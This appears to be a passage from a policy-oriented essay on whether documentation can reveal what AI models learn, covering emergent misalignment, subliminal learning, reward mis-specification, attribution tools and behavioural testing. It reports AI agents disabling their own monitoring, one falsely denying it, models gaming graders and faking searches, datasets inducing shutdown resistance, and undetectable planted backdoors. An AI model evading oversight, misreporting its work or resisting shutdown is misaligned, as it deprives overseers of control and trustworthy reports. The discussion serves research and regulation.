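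Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and graded its answers to 44 unrelated questions, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

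Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. The control sets of correct advice or secure code did not, so neither the topics nor fine-tuning itself caused the effect. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A developer who had not noticed the errors would describe the data as 6,000 health questions with answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code it took 75%. A useful description would therefore have to include the error rate, which the developer may not know.

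To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes internally) as sums of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of the features respond to a recognisable kind of text. Of the dictionary's 2.1 million features, the team picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning. They added each one to the original model's activations, subtracted it from those of the misaligned models, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

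In ordinary web text, the strongest of the ten features responded mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues propose that during pretraining the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including bad ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. The team also got the effect from reinforcement learning, where the model receives a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. A score carries much less information than a written answer, which suggests that the model already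 had the character and training only strengthened it.

Later work supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

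To predict the effect of the insecure code, a reader would therefore need to know about the model as well as the code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the untuned model's activations on the test questions could predict some of the differences in alignment scores after fine-tuning, though they treat this as a tentative signal.

Readers of these papers can now guess that training a model on thousands of bad answers is risky whatever their subject, so emergent misalignment is no longer a good example of something nobody could predict. But researchers discovered it by training a model and observing its behavior, and they could not have learned of it from a fuller description of the 6,000 tasks.

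### Traits passed on in lists of numbers

A careful reader could have found something to dislike in the insecure code. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case where the data looked entirely harmless, and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

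An accurate description of this dataset would be "10,000 lists of three-digit numbers". Neither a longer description nor the full dataset would show a reader what the model learned, because no list mentions an animal.

The instruction to love cats makes the teacher slightly more likely to produce certain digits, and fine-tuning moves the student's probabilities the same way. The same weights produce both digits and words, so a change that makes certain digits more likely can also make "cat" more likely. Nief and colleagues cite a finding by Schrodi and others that the effect disappears if training skips the places where teacher and student would have predicted different digits.

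A related method makes it clearer why the content alone can't reveal the trait. Logit-linear selection is one of four methods that Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used to create datasets with hidden effects. It takes an ordinary collection of prompts x and responses y, and gives each pair a score:

score = log p(y | instruction, x) − log p(y | x).

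The score measures how much more likely a response becomes when the model is instructed to have some trait. The method trains only on the highest-scoring pairs. Because the score is calculated from one model's probabilities, the same pair can score high with one model and near zero with another. The signal therefore depends on both the text and the model, and describing the text captures only part of it. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student share a starting model.

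Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common and cheap fine-tuning method that freezes each original table of weights W₀ and trains only a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are two narrow tables, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. The effect was weak at very low ranks, grew as the rank rose, and faded at high ranks. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one setting, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning. The figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt used during fine-tuning.

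This makes accidental subliminal learning in large training runs less worrying, but it also makes subliminal learning harder to predict, because a reader would need to know the LoRA rank and system prompt as well as the data and the models.

A record of where data came from is worth having. If the developer wrote that "a model with instructions to love cats wrote these numbers", any reader would be suspicious of the lists. But the record helps only if somebody knows about the teacher's trait. If the teacher had picked up a habit that nobody had noticed, the record would give readers no reason for suspicion.

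### Rewards that taught the wrong lesson

Developers also train chatbots by reinforcement learning, usually with several reward signals that rate each response. Documentation can state what each signal was meant to encourage, but the model may learn something else that earned the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple example. A game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than look for the coin.

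The same thing happens in commercial products. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

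OpenAI could truthfully have described the recipe as adding user feedback to make the model more helpful. Its published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, so someone who read them would have expected the opposite of what happened. Testing didn't catch the problem either. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

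OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful case in more detail. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% and use of "gremlin" rose 52%, and the next models used such words even more. Investigators noticed that the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

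OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher. That did not explain why goblins also appeared in other styles, since OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy one. But over the course of training, the words became more common without the Nerdy instructions by nearly the same proportion as with them. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then made this worse, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and those outputs now contained goblins.

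In this case, a complete description of the reward would have been "favours a playful, nerdy style", which would not have pointed to goblins. Even the developer found the link only by comparing outputs. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to keep the creatures out of its responses.

Ye and colleagues report that a dataset for teaching business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after release. Anthropic left that part of the training out of Opus 4.8 and had an AI system review several hundred thousand of the new model's reinforcement learning transcripts. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the point of the task. Anthropic caught this before release because the review covered the model's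 behaviour during training as well as the tasks and rewards.

### How well experts predict from the data itself

Ye and colleagues produced 6,575 such datasets, so these examples are not just a handful of oddities. Each dataset has about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers and is meant to induce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving or talking as if it were the 19th century. The researchers' programs generated candidate datasets, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on each, and looked for ones that induced the behaviour while seeming natural and giving no hint of it. One of the final datasets consists of everyday questions, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

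They then showed 64 of the datasets to 25 machine-learning researchers, who had to choose which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. After dropping four researchers who failed an attention check, the team had 168 predictions, and 63% were right. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets cause several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. When only the behaviour the dataset was built to produce counted, the researchers scored 21%, against 12.5% for chance.

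OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did better, with 86%, or 57% on the stricter count. The higher figure somewhat overstates how well it did, because when it missed the intended behaviour it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which happened to be true of 67% of the datasets.

The search targeted datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, so these scores probably understate how well people would do on ordinary ones. But the participants had advantages that a reader of documentation lacks. They could open all the examples and had a list of eight possible answers, while a regulator gets a summary and has to think of the possible side effects without help.

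The effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when the team fine-tuned the model again. Still, 72% of the datasets caused the same behaviour in all five other models the team tried. Among the datasets whose effects AI readers had failed to guess, the figure was 53%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects come largely from the data rather than from one particular model, which makes it reasonable to try to predict them from the data. This is more hopeful than the findings on subliminal learning.

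### Predicting with the data and a model

Several methods run the data through a model and do better than reading it. One uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as flattery. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers use them to screen data before training. The developer runs the examples through the untuned model, measures how strongly the activations point in the trait's direction, and flags the examples that score high. This only works for traits that already have a vector.

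Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a similar approach that doesn't need a vector for each trait. They average the model's activations over the training examples, then add this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations of the untuned model while it answers test questions. This is meant to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights, and it takes about a fifth of the computing time.

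They tested it on four datasets that make a model prefer a particular animal, person or place. People and AI systems had already filtered out any visible reference to these. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o both predicted no effect. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that name the favoured animal, person or place.

| Favoured thing | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Prediction |
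|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The method predicted the right direction in three of four cases, but it missed most of the effect for Reagan. With New York City, fine-tuning almost wiped out a preference that the method predicted would grow. The team also tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, which a developer who didn't know the outcome could not do. Every example in these datasets carried the bias, whereas real training data would mix biased and unbiased examples.

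Other tools start from a model's output and look for the training text behind it. Influence functions estimate how the loss on an output q would change if a training example z had been missing. The standard formula is

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss on the training example z and the output q. If the gradients point the same way, a training step that improved the model on z would also have made q more likely. H describes how the average loss curves around the final weights. For a model with 100 million weights, H has 10^16 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ran until the loss could fall no further, which is rarely true of language models.

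In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions pick out the right training examples. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion word pieces of text. For each grammatical pattern or fact, they trained a second model on the same text without the sentences that contained it. For the test items that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten sentences ranked "most influential" were among those removed.

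For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the best method's top ten results came from the right place. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", only 30% did, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search. For facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, the best result was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things, such as Paris without France.

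Many of the "wrong" sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose patterns that seemed to depend on specific examples. A tendency absorbed from thousands of stories about villains would probably be harder to trace to particular sentences.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler method that works on trillions of word pieces. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the program looks up, for each word of a model's answer, the longest passage starting there that appears word for word in the training text. It then trims the passages to whole words and drops any that lie inside a longer match. In a short biography of Celine Dion, for instance, it matches phrases about her birthplace and her win at Eurovision.

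Searching for matches works well for showing that a model has repeated something, and poorly when the model has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this approach on code with renamed variables. It did well on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 word pieces it did much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. It would also be little use for the cases above. A search for matches to "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" would lead to web pages about cats, although the cause was a file of numbers.

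Different attribution methods can also point to different training examples, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer who publishes an attribution analysis should probably use more than one method.

OLMoTrace needs the full training text and the model's answer, and the methods that use activations or gradients need the training examples and the weights, so none of these tools can run on a description. Outsiders can use them on fully open models such as OLMo and Pythia, but for most commercial models only the developer has everything they require.

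## Do the developers know what their model learned?

The fourth premise of the case against documentation is that developers have no full account of what their models learned. If anyone had such an account, it should be the developer of a commercial model, who has the training data, the weights and the staff who ran the training.

### What developers can state in advance

Developers know a good deal about their models. They know the architecture, the loss formula, where the data came from and how the model scored on the tests they ran. They can also forecast fairly well how its average error will fall as they spend more on training. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, points out that a network's capabilities follow a power law in the computing power that goes into training it. For the loss, researchers often write this as

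loss = E + A × C^−b,

where C is the computing power, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and b are constants that developers estimate from small training runs. If b is 0.3, ten times the computing power halves the avoidable part of the loss, and a hundred times cuts it to a quarter. A developer who has trained a series of small models can therefore estimate the loss of a much larger one before building it.

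The loss is an average, so a rare behaviour barely affects it. Suppose one word turns up once in every million, and one version of a model gives it a probability of 1/2 while another gives it 1/1,000. The loss on that word differs by about 6.2, but the average loss differs by only 0.0000062, too little to notice on a graph. How a model treats an unusual CV could easily depend on differences of this size.

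Belrose also argues that abilities which seem to appear suddenly in larger models improve gradually and predictably when researchers choose a suitable measure. For example, if a task needs ten correct steps in a row, and accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 90%, success on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 35%. The improvement looks sudden if researchers count only completed tasks, but steady if they track individual steps. This is a fair reason to think developers can predict what their models will learn, but it applies only to abilities that somebody has thought to measure, and nobody at OpenAI was measuring mentions of goblins.

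### What developers say about their own understanding

Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", referring to his company, Anthropic, and the whole field. A footnote to the essay explains that developers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm, and the model's mechanisms emerge from these. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener's choice of species, water, light and trellis determines roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. When a model summarises a financial document, its developers cannot say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake on a task it usually gets right.

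Amodei argues that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour they never intended, because they don't understand their models' mechanisms. He adds that they can find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) only by trying prompts until one works.

Amodei had a reason to stress the gap, because he was arguing for more interpretability research, which Anthropic does and hopes to profit from. But his essay also gives a good reason to believe him. The law requires lenders to be able to explain some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, and Amodei says this keeps AI models out of those uses. A company that could explain its models' decisions could sell the models to those lenders, so it would lose money by keeping the explanations to itself.

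Anthropic has made similar statements elsewhere. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) describes models' apparent awareness of their own situation as a symptom of something complex inside them "which we can neither fully explain or predict". Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing on their own. It also says that even when the company's researchers look inside a model, "we don't immediately understand what we're seeing", although they have since learned to read some of the patterns.

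### Secrecy, lack of skill and the model itself

In her 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, described three kinds of opacity. The first two can keep outsiders from understanding an AI system whether or not it uses a neural network. Companies and governments keep some systems secret, and most people lack the technical skill to read code. The third affects even experts, because learned models handle so many variables at once that their calculations don't match the way people reason.

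Documentation can end secrecy about anything the developer knows. The bank that scores loan applicants with a 15-row table could publish the table. Documentation can also help people without technical skill if it is written for them. An applicant who can't read code could follow a page that explains the 15 rows and works through an example, but would still need an expert to check that the bank's software uses that table.

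Documentation does little to make a learned model less opaque, because the people writing it have as much trouble seeing what the model learned as the people reading it. An engineer at the firm with the CV-scoring network can open every file and has the skill to read the code, but still has to run some CVs through the network to find out how it treats a career gap.

A vendor can also use the model's opacity to justify withholding information it does have. A firm that tells a regulator "nobody knows how it works" may be right about the mechanism and still hold internal test results broken down by age and sex, customer complaints and a list of known failures. A law can require the firm to hand these over, so not being able to describe the learned function is a poor excuse for a short technical file.

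### What programmers know and documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and considered documentation secondary.

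His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler for a programming language, and a second group wanted to adapt it for a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group received the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from the original programmers. In several major cases, its proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities described at length in the documentation, and patched on additions that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The original programmers spotted these cases at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without that advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure ineffective.

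Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it for years. They relied almost entirely on the annotated program text and what they already knew, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the producer's programmers could clear up easily.

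Naur thought that no amount of extra writing would close this gap. Someone who holds the theory of a program can see that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and Naur believed that people can't reduce this ability to rules, any more than they can write down criteria for recognising a face or a tune. He concluded that re-establishing a program's theory from its documentation alone was "strictly impossible". Two cases from his own or his colleagues' experience are limited evidence for such a strong claim, and he softened it a few lines later by calling such attempts costly and likely to produce a somewhat different theory.

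On Naur's account, a programmer who holds the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why it is the way it is, and work out how to change the program when the demands on it change. The people who train a model can do all of this for the training code but very little of it for the weights. They usually cannot say what a given weight is for, and they can justify its value only by saying that many small corrections produced it. To change the model's behaviour, they generally train it further or add an instruction, as OpenAI did to keep goblins out of Codex's responses, and then check whether it worked.

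Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently to requests to change it. By this standard, a trained network is dead as soon as it is finished, because no team ever held its theory.

This matters in practice to regulators. The group adapting the compiler could fill gaps in the documents by asking the people who wrote the compiler, and an inspector of ordinary software can do the same. An inspector who interviews the team behind a language model will learn a lot about the training recipe and test results, including things nobody documented, but probably won't get a full account of how the model decides.

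Naur's argument also suggests that a model's developers may know more than they can write down. The expert testers who felt that OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was slightly off seem to have had this kind of knowledge, and OpenAI would have done well to act on it. But they gained it by watching the model's answers, as any heavy user can. Naur's programmers, unlike the testers, could also point to the part of the program responsible for a behavior.

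### Is the recipe the right thing to understand?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that nobody can explain a trained network, but they think the recipe for making one offers a more useful kind of understanding. A few screens of code can define a network that plays Go, and students learn to understand that code. After training, researchers also have every weight and operation, which together completely describe the calculation. Yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to explain how such a network chooses one move over another.

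Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that some abilities have no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact set of rules for judging a position, and a player who had learned any small number of rules would still gain a lot from learning the rest. Lillicrap and Kording expect systems with broader abilities to be even harder to summarise, because most of what such a system stores comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could work out these facts from a general principle.

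Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the workings of a brain can be summarised the way physicists summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. They make the same argument about neural networks. They advise studying the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, which fit in a few equations and allow researchers to build new variants and predict what some changes will do.

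The European form asks for much the same things, so on this view it has the right fields. I think the argument is largely correct for an engineer.

Someone who had an image classifier's weights but didn't know how training works could do little with them beyond the classifier's existing task.

A job applicant has different needs because they face one particular existing model. The recipe determines only some of that model's behaviour, as the BERT runs showed, and nobody can work out even that part from the recipe.

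The lack of a short description also matters less for single facts about a model than for the whole function. Lillicrap and Kording remark that knowledge which halves the number of possible Go games is essentially useless, because there are more than 10^(10^48) games and half of that is still an unimaginable number. Whether a hiring model marks applicants down for career gaps is a similar yes-or-no fact. Knowing it would reveal almost nothing about the whole learned function, but it takes one sentence to write down, and it is what the applicant wanted to know. Developers could discover and document many such facts.

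In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording allowed that people might one day understand trained networks, or that a future AI might if people could not.

### Reading and changing every weight

Belrose is more optimistic about what developers can see. She calls neural networks "white boxes" because developers have "full read-write access to their internals". They can read every weight and use gradients to improve the network on any measure they choose. Parents and teachers have to rely on example, reward and punishment, because nobody can record most of what happens among a human brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Belrose argues that developers' access makes training almost impossible to trick. Training favours the simplest solution that performs well, so it would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, which would add nothing to performance.

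Access to a model's weights is very useful because engineers can change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples. An engineer who has a large compiled program without its source code can also read every byte of the file, but may need months to change what the program does.

Replying to Quintin Pope and Belrose in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) suggested dropping the terms "black box" and "white box", which different fields use differently. He offered two statements that he hoped both sides could accept. First, anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it. Second, if the model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to give a satisfying reason why it didn't answer "banana".

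Byrnes contrasted this with an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure. Its designers could probably work out why fairly quickly, and programmers who know the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can often explain its odd behaviour within minutes. "Decades" was a guess. Researchers can now trace some simple answers through a model, but the contrast probably still holds for most outputs.

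Both statements can be true because a gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights to make "apple" less likely, and developers can compute it without knowing why the model preferred "apple". It also doesn't show which other behaviours will change. When Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the model learned to write insecure code as intended, but its answers about humans and AI changed too.

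Belrose's argument about secret plans has a related weakness, because training puts little direct pressure on behaviour that would appear only in situations the training examples don't cover. The preference for simple solutions may still remove some of that behaviour, but nobody can confirm this from the gradient. Developers can use read-write access to correct such behaviour only after they notice it.

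### Investigating after something goes wrong

Developers often notice a behaviour only when people start using the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work on long tasks and released to a limited number of its own staff. OpenAI reported seeing "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations" and paused access. It then used the failures to write new tests, improve the model's alignment on long tasks and monitor whole sequences of actions. It also gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

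A technical file written before staff began using the model could have reported every test result accurately and still missed these failures. The new tests would improve the next version of the file, but they cover failures that OpenAI has already seen. The company could have taken all of these steps without knowing why the model behaved as it did.

In October 2026 OpenAI said that it lacked an explanation. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. On 3 October an agent repairing software turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send any messages during a search of old ones, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program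 to a new setup removed the program's connection to the monitoring system to make it match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the connection.

OpenAI knew which instructions the agents had misapplied, and that both had considered whether to keep the safeguards before weakening them. But it did not have a "satisfying explanation" of why they decided as they did. It suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pushed too hard to finish their tasks, and said it was developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

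Researchers could distinguish over-persistence from a tendency to evade monitoring by setting up many similar tasks, varying only the component that gets in the agent's way, and comparing how often the agent removes it. A merely over-persistent agent should remove a safety monitor about as often as an equally inconvenient spelling checker, while an agent that tends to evade monitoring should remove the monitor more often. The false denial is harder to explain as over-persistence, but models also make false statements about their own work when they have nothing to gain, so the denial doesn't show which explanation is correct.

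OpenAI had the weights, the training data, the logs and the staff who trained the models, but two weeks after the incidents it still had only a hypothesis. It may find the answer later, as it did with the goblins. But nobody at the company knew the explanation for the goblins until investigators compared the training outputs, so nobody could have entered it on a form when the model was released.

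## What can outsiders learn by testing the model?

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could notice the goblins without knowing about the reward behind them. Outsiders can learn more through behavioural probing, which means choosing inputs and studying the outputs. This requires only query access.

### What a test adds to a document

Test results are the part of a technical file or system card that comes closest to describing the learned function, because they cover the finished model rather than how it was made. But the developer chooses the tests, and a reader with a different question can't answer it from a table of scores.

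Published scores can also change. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had raised some of the figures for its model Astra and was still changing others after launch. Outsiders who can run the same tests can check both versions themselves.

Testing shows how one particular model responds to inputs the outsider chooses, which is useful because two training runs of the same recipe can produce models that differ on exactly the cases someone cares about. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model gives lower scores to people with career gaps could take 1,000 real CVs, add a one-year gap to a copy of each, and have the model score both versions. Only the gap differs within each pair, so any consistent difference in score comes from the gap. If scores fall by 4 points on average, and the falls have a standard deviation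 of 10 points, the standard error is 10/√1,000, or about 0.3. The average effect on CVs like these is then very probably between 3.4 and 4.6 points. The auditor can learn this without seeing the model's training data or weights.

Independent testers also put the same questions to models from competing companies. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, for example, uses 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas to test how often models guess when they don't know a fact. The score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

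In one 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came second with a score of 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67%. This implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer only about 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, then, it gave a wrong one roughly three times out of four. Leading models differ greatly in how often they do this. In late 2026 the firm reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. A hospital or law firm choosing between them would want to know this, and it would be hard to infer from a description of how each company trained its model.

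Even a good test's results need careful interpretation. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest guessing rate in that ranking, at 1%. A model that nearly always declines to answer would score well on this measure but be of little use. Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 to remove questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

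The firm keeps some questions private, because a developer could train a model on the public ones. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, so the ranking would be almost the same on either set. That is reassuring, but the correlation would not reveal a gain on the public questions that all the models shared.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an outsider sends a model 10,000 requests and finds no failures at all. If the model fails on a fraction p of requests, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

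(1 − p)^n.

The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 clean tests the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. That sounds small, but if people use the model 100 million times a day, it allows up to 30,000 failures a day.

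| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true number of failures could be zero. But lowering the limit to one failure a day would require testing as many requests as the model receives in three days. The bound also depends on the grader recognising failures, and it doubles if the grader misses half of them.

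The bound applies only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of users write in a language that the test set leaves out, and the model fails on 5% of their requests. The overall failure rate is then 0.1%, or 100,000 failures a day. That is more than three times what the bound allows, even though the model passed all 10,000 tests and the calculation was correct.

A behaviour that needs a rare cue is harder still to catch. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains one particular sequence of five word pieces. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 such sequences, and a tester trying a million every second would need about ten billion years to try them all. Running more ordinary tests barely helps. The failure rate in real use is also no longer a matter of chance, because anyone who knows the sequence can trigger the behaviour at will.

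Some search methods are more efficient than trying every sequence, but they can't always succeed. Goldwasser and co-authors proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that nobody could feasibly find by querying it. The theorem is about deliberate sabotage, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training hides behaviour this well. But if a model's maker has a motive to hide something, passing tests can't rule out planted behaviour.

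### Testing on real conversations

The mismatch between tests and real use is easier to reduce. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method they developed at OpenAI. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts how often the replies show each of about 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gives a forecast for the released model. After release, the team checks the forecast by repeating the count on real traffic.

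For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the actual rates. The forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour had become at least 1.5 times more or less common since the previous model. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, in the categories it covers. Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

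Overall, the method did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, an assumption that did well because many rates barely changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the live product, which they regard as fixable.

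Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these chats. They note that in a sample this size, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. They compared the results with the models' real failure rates.

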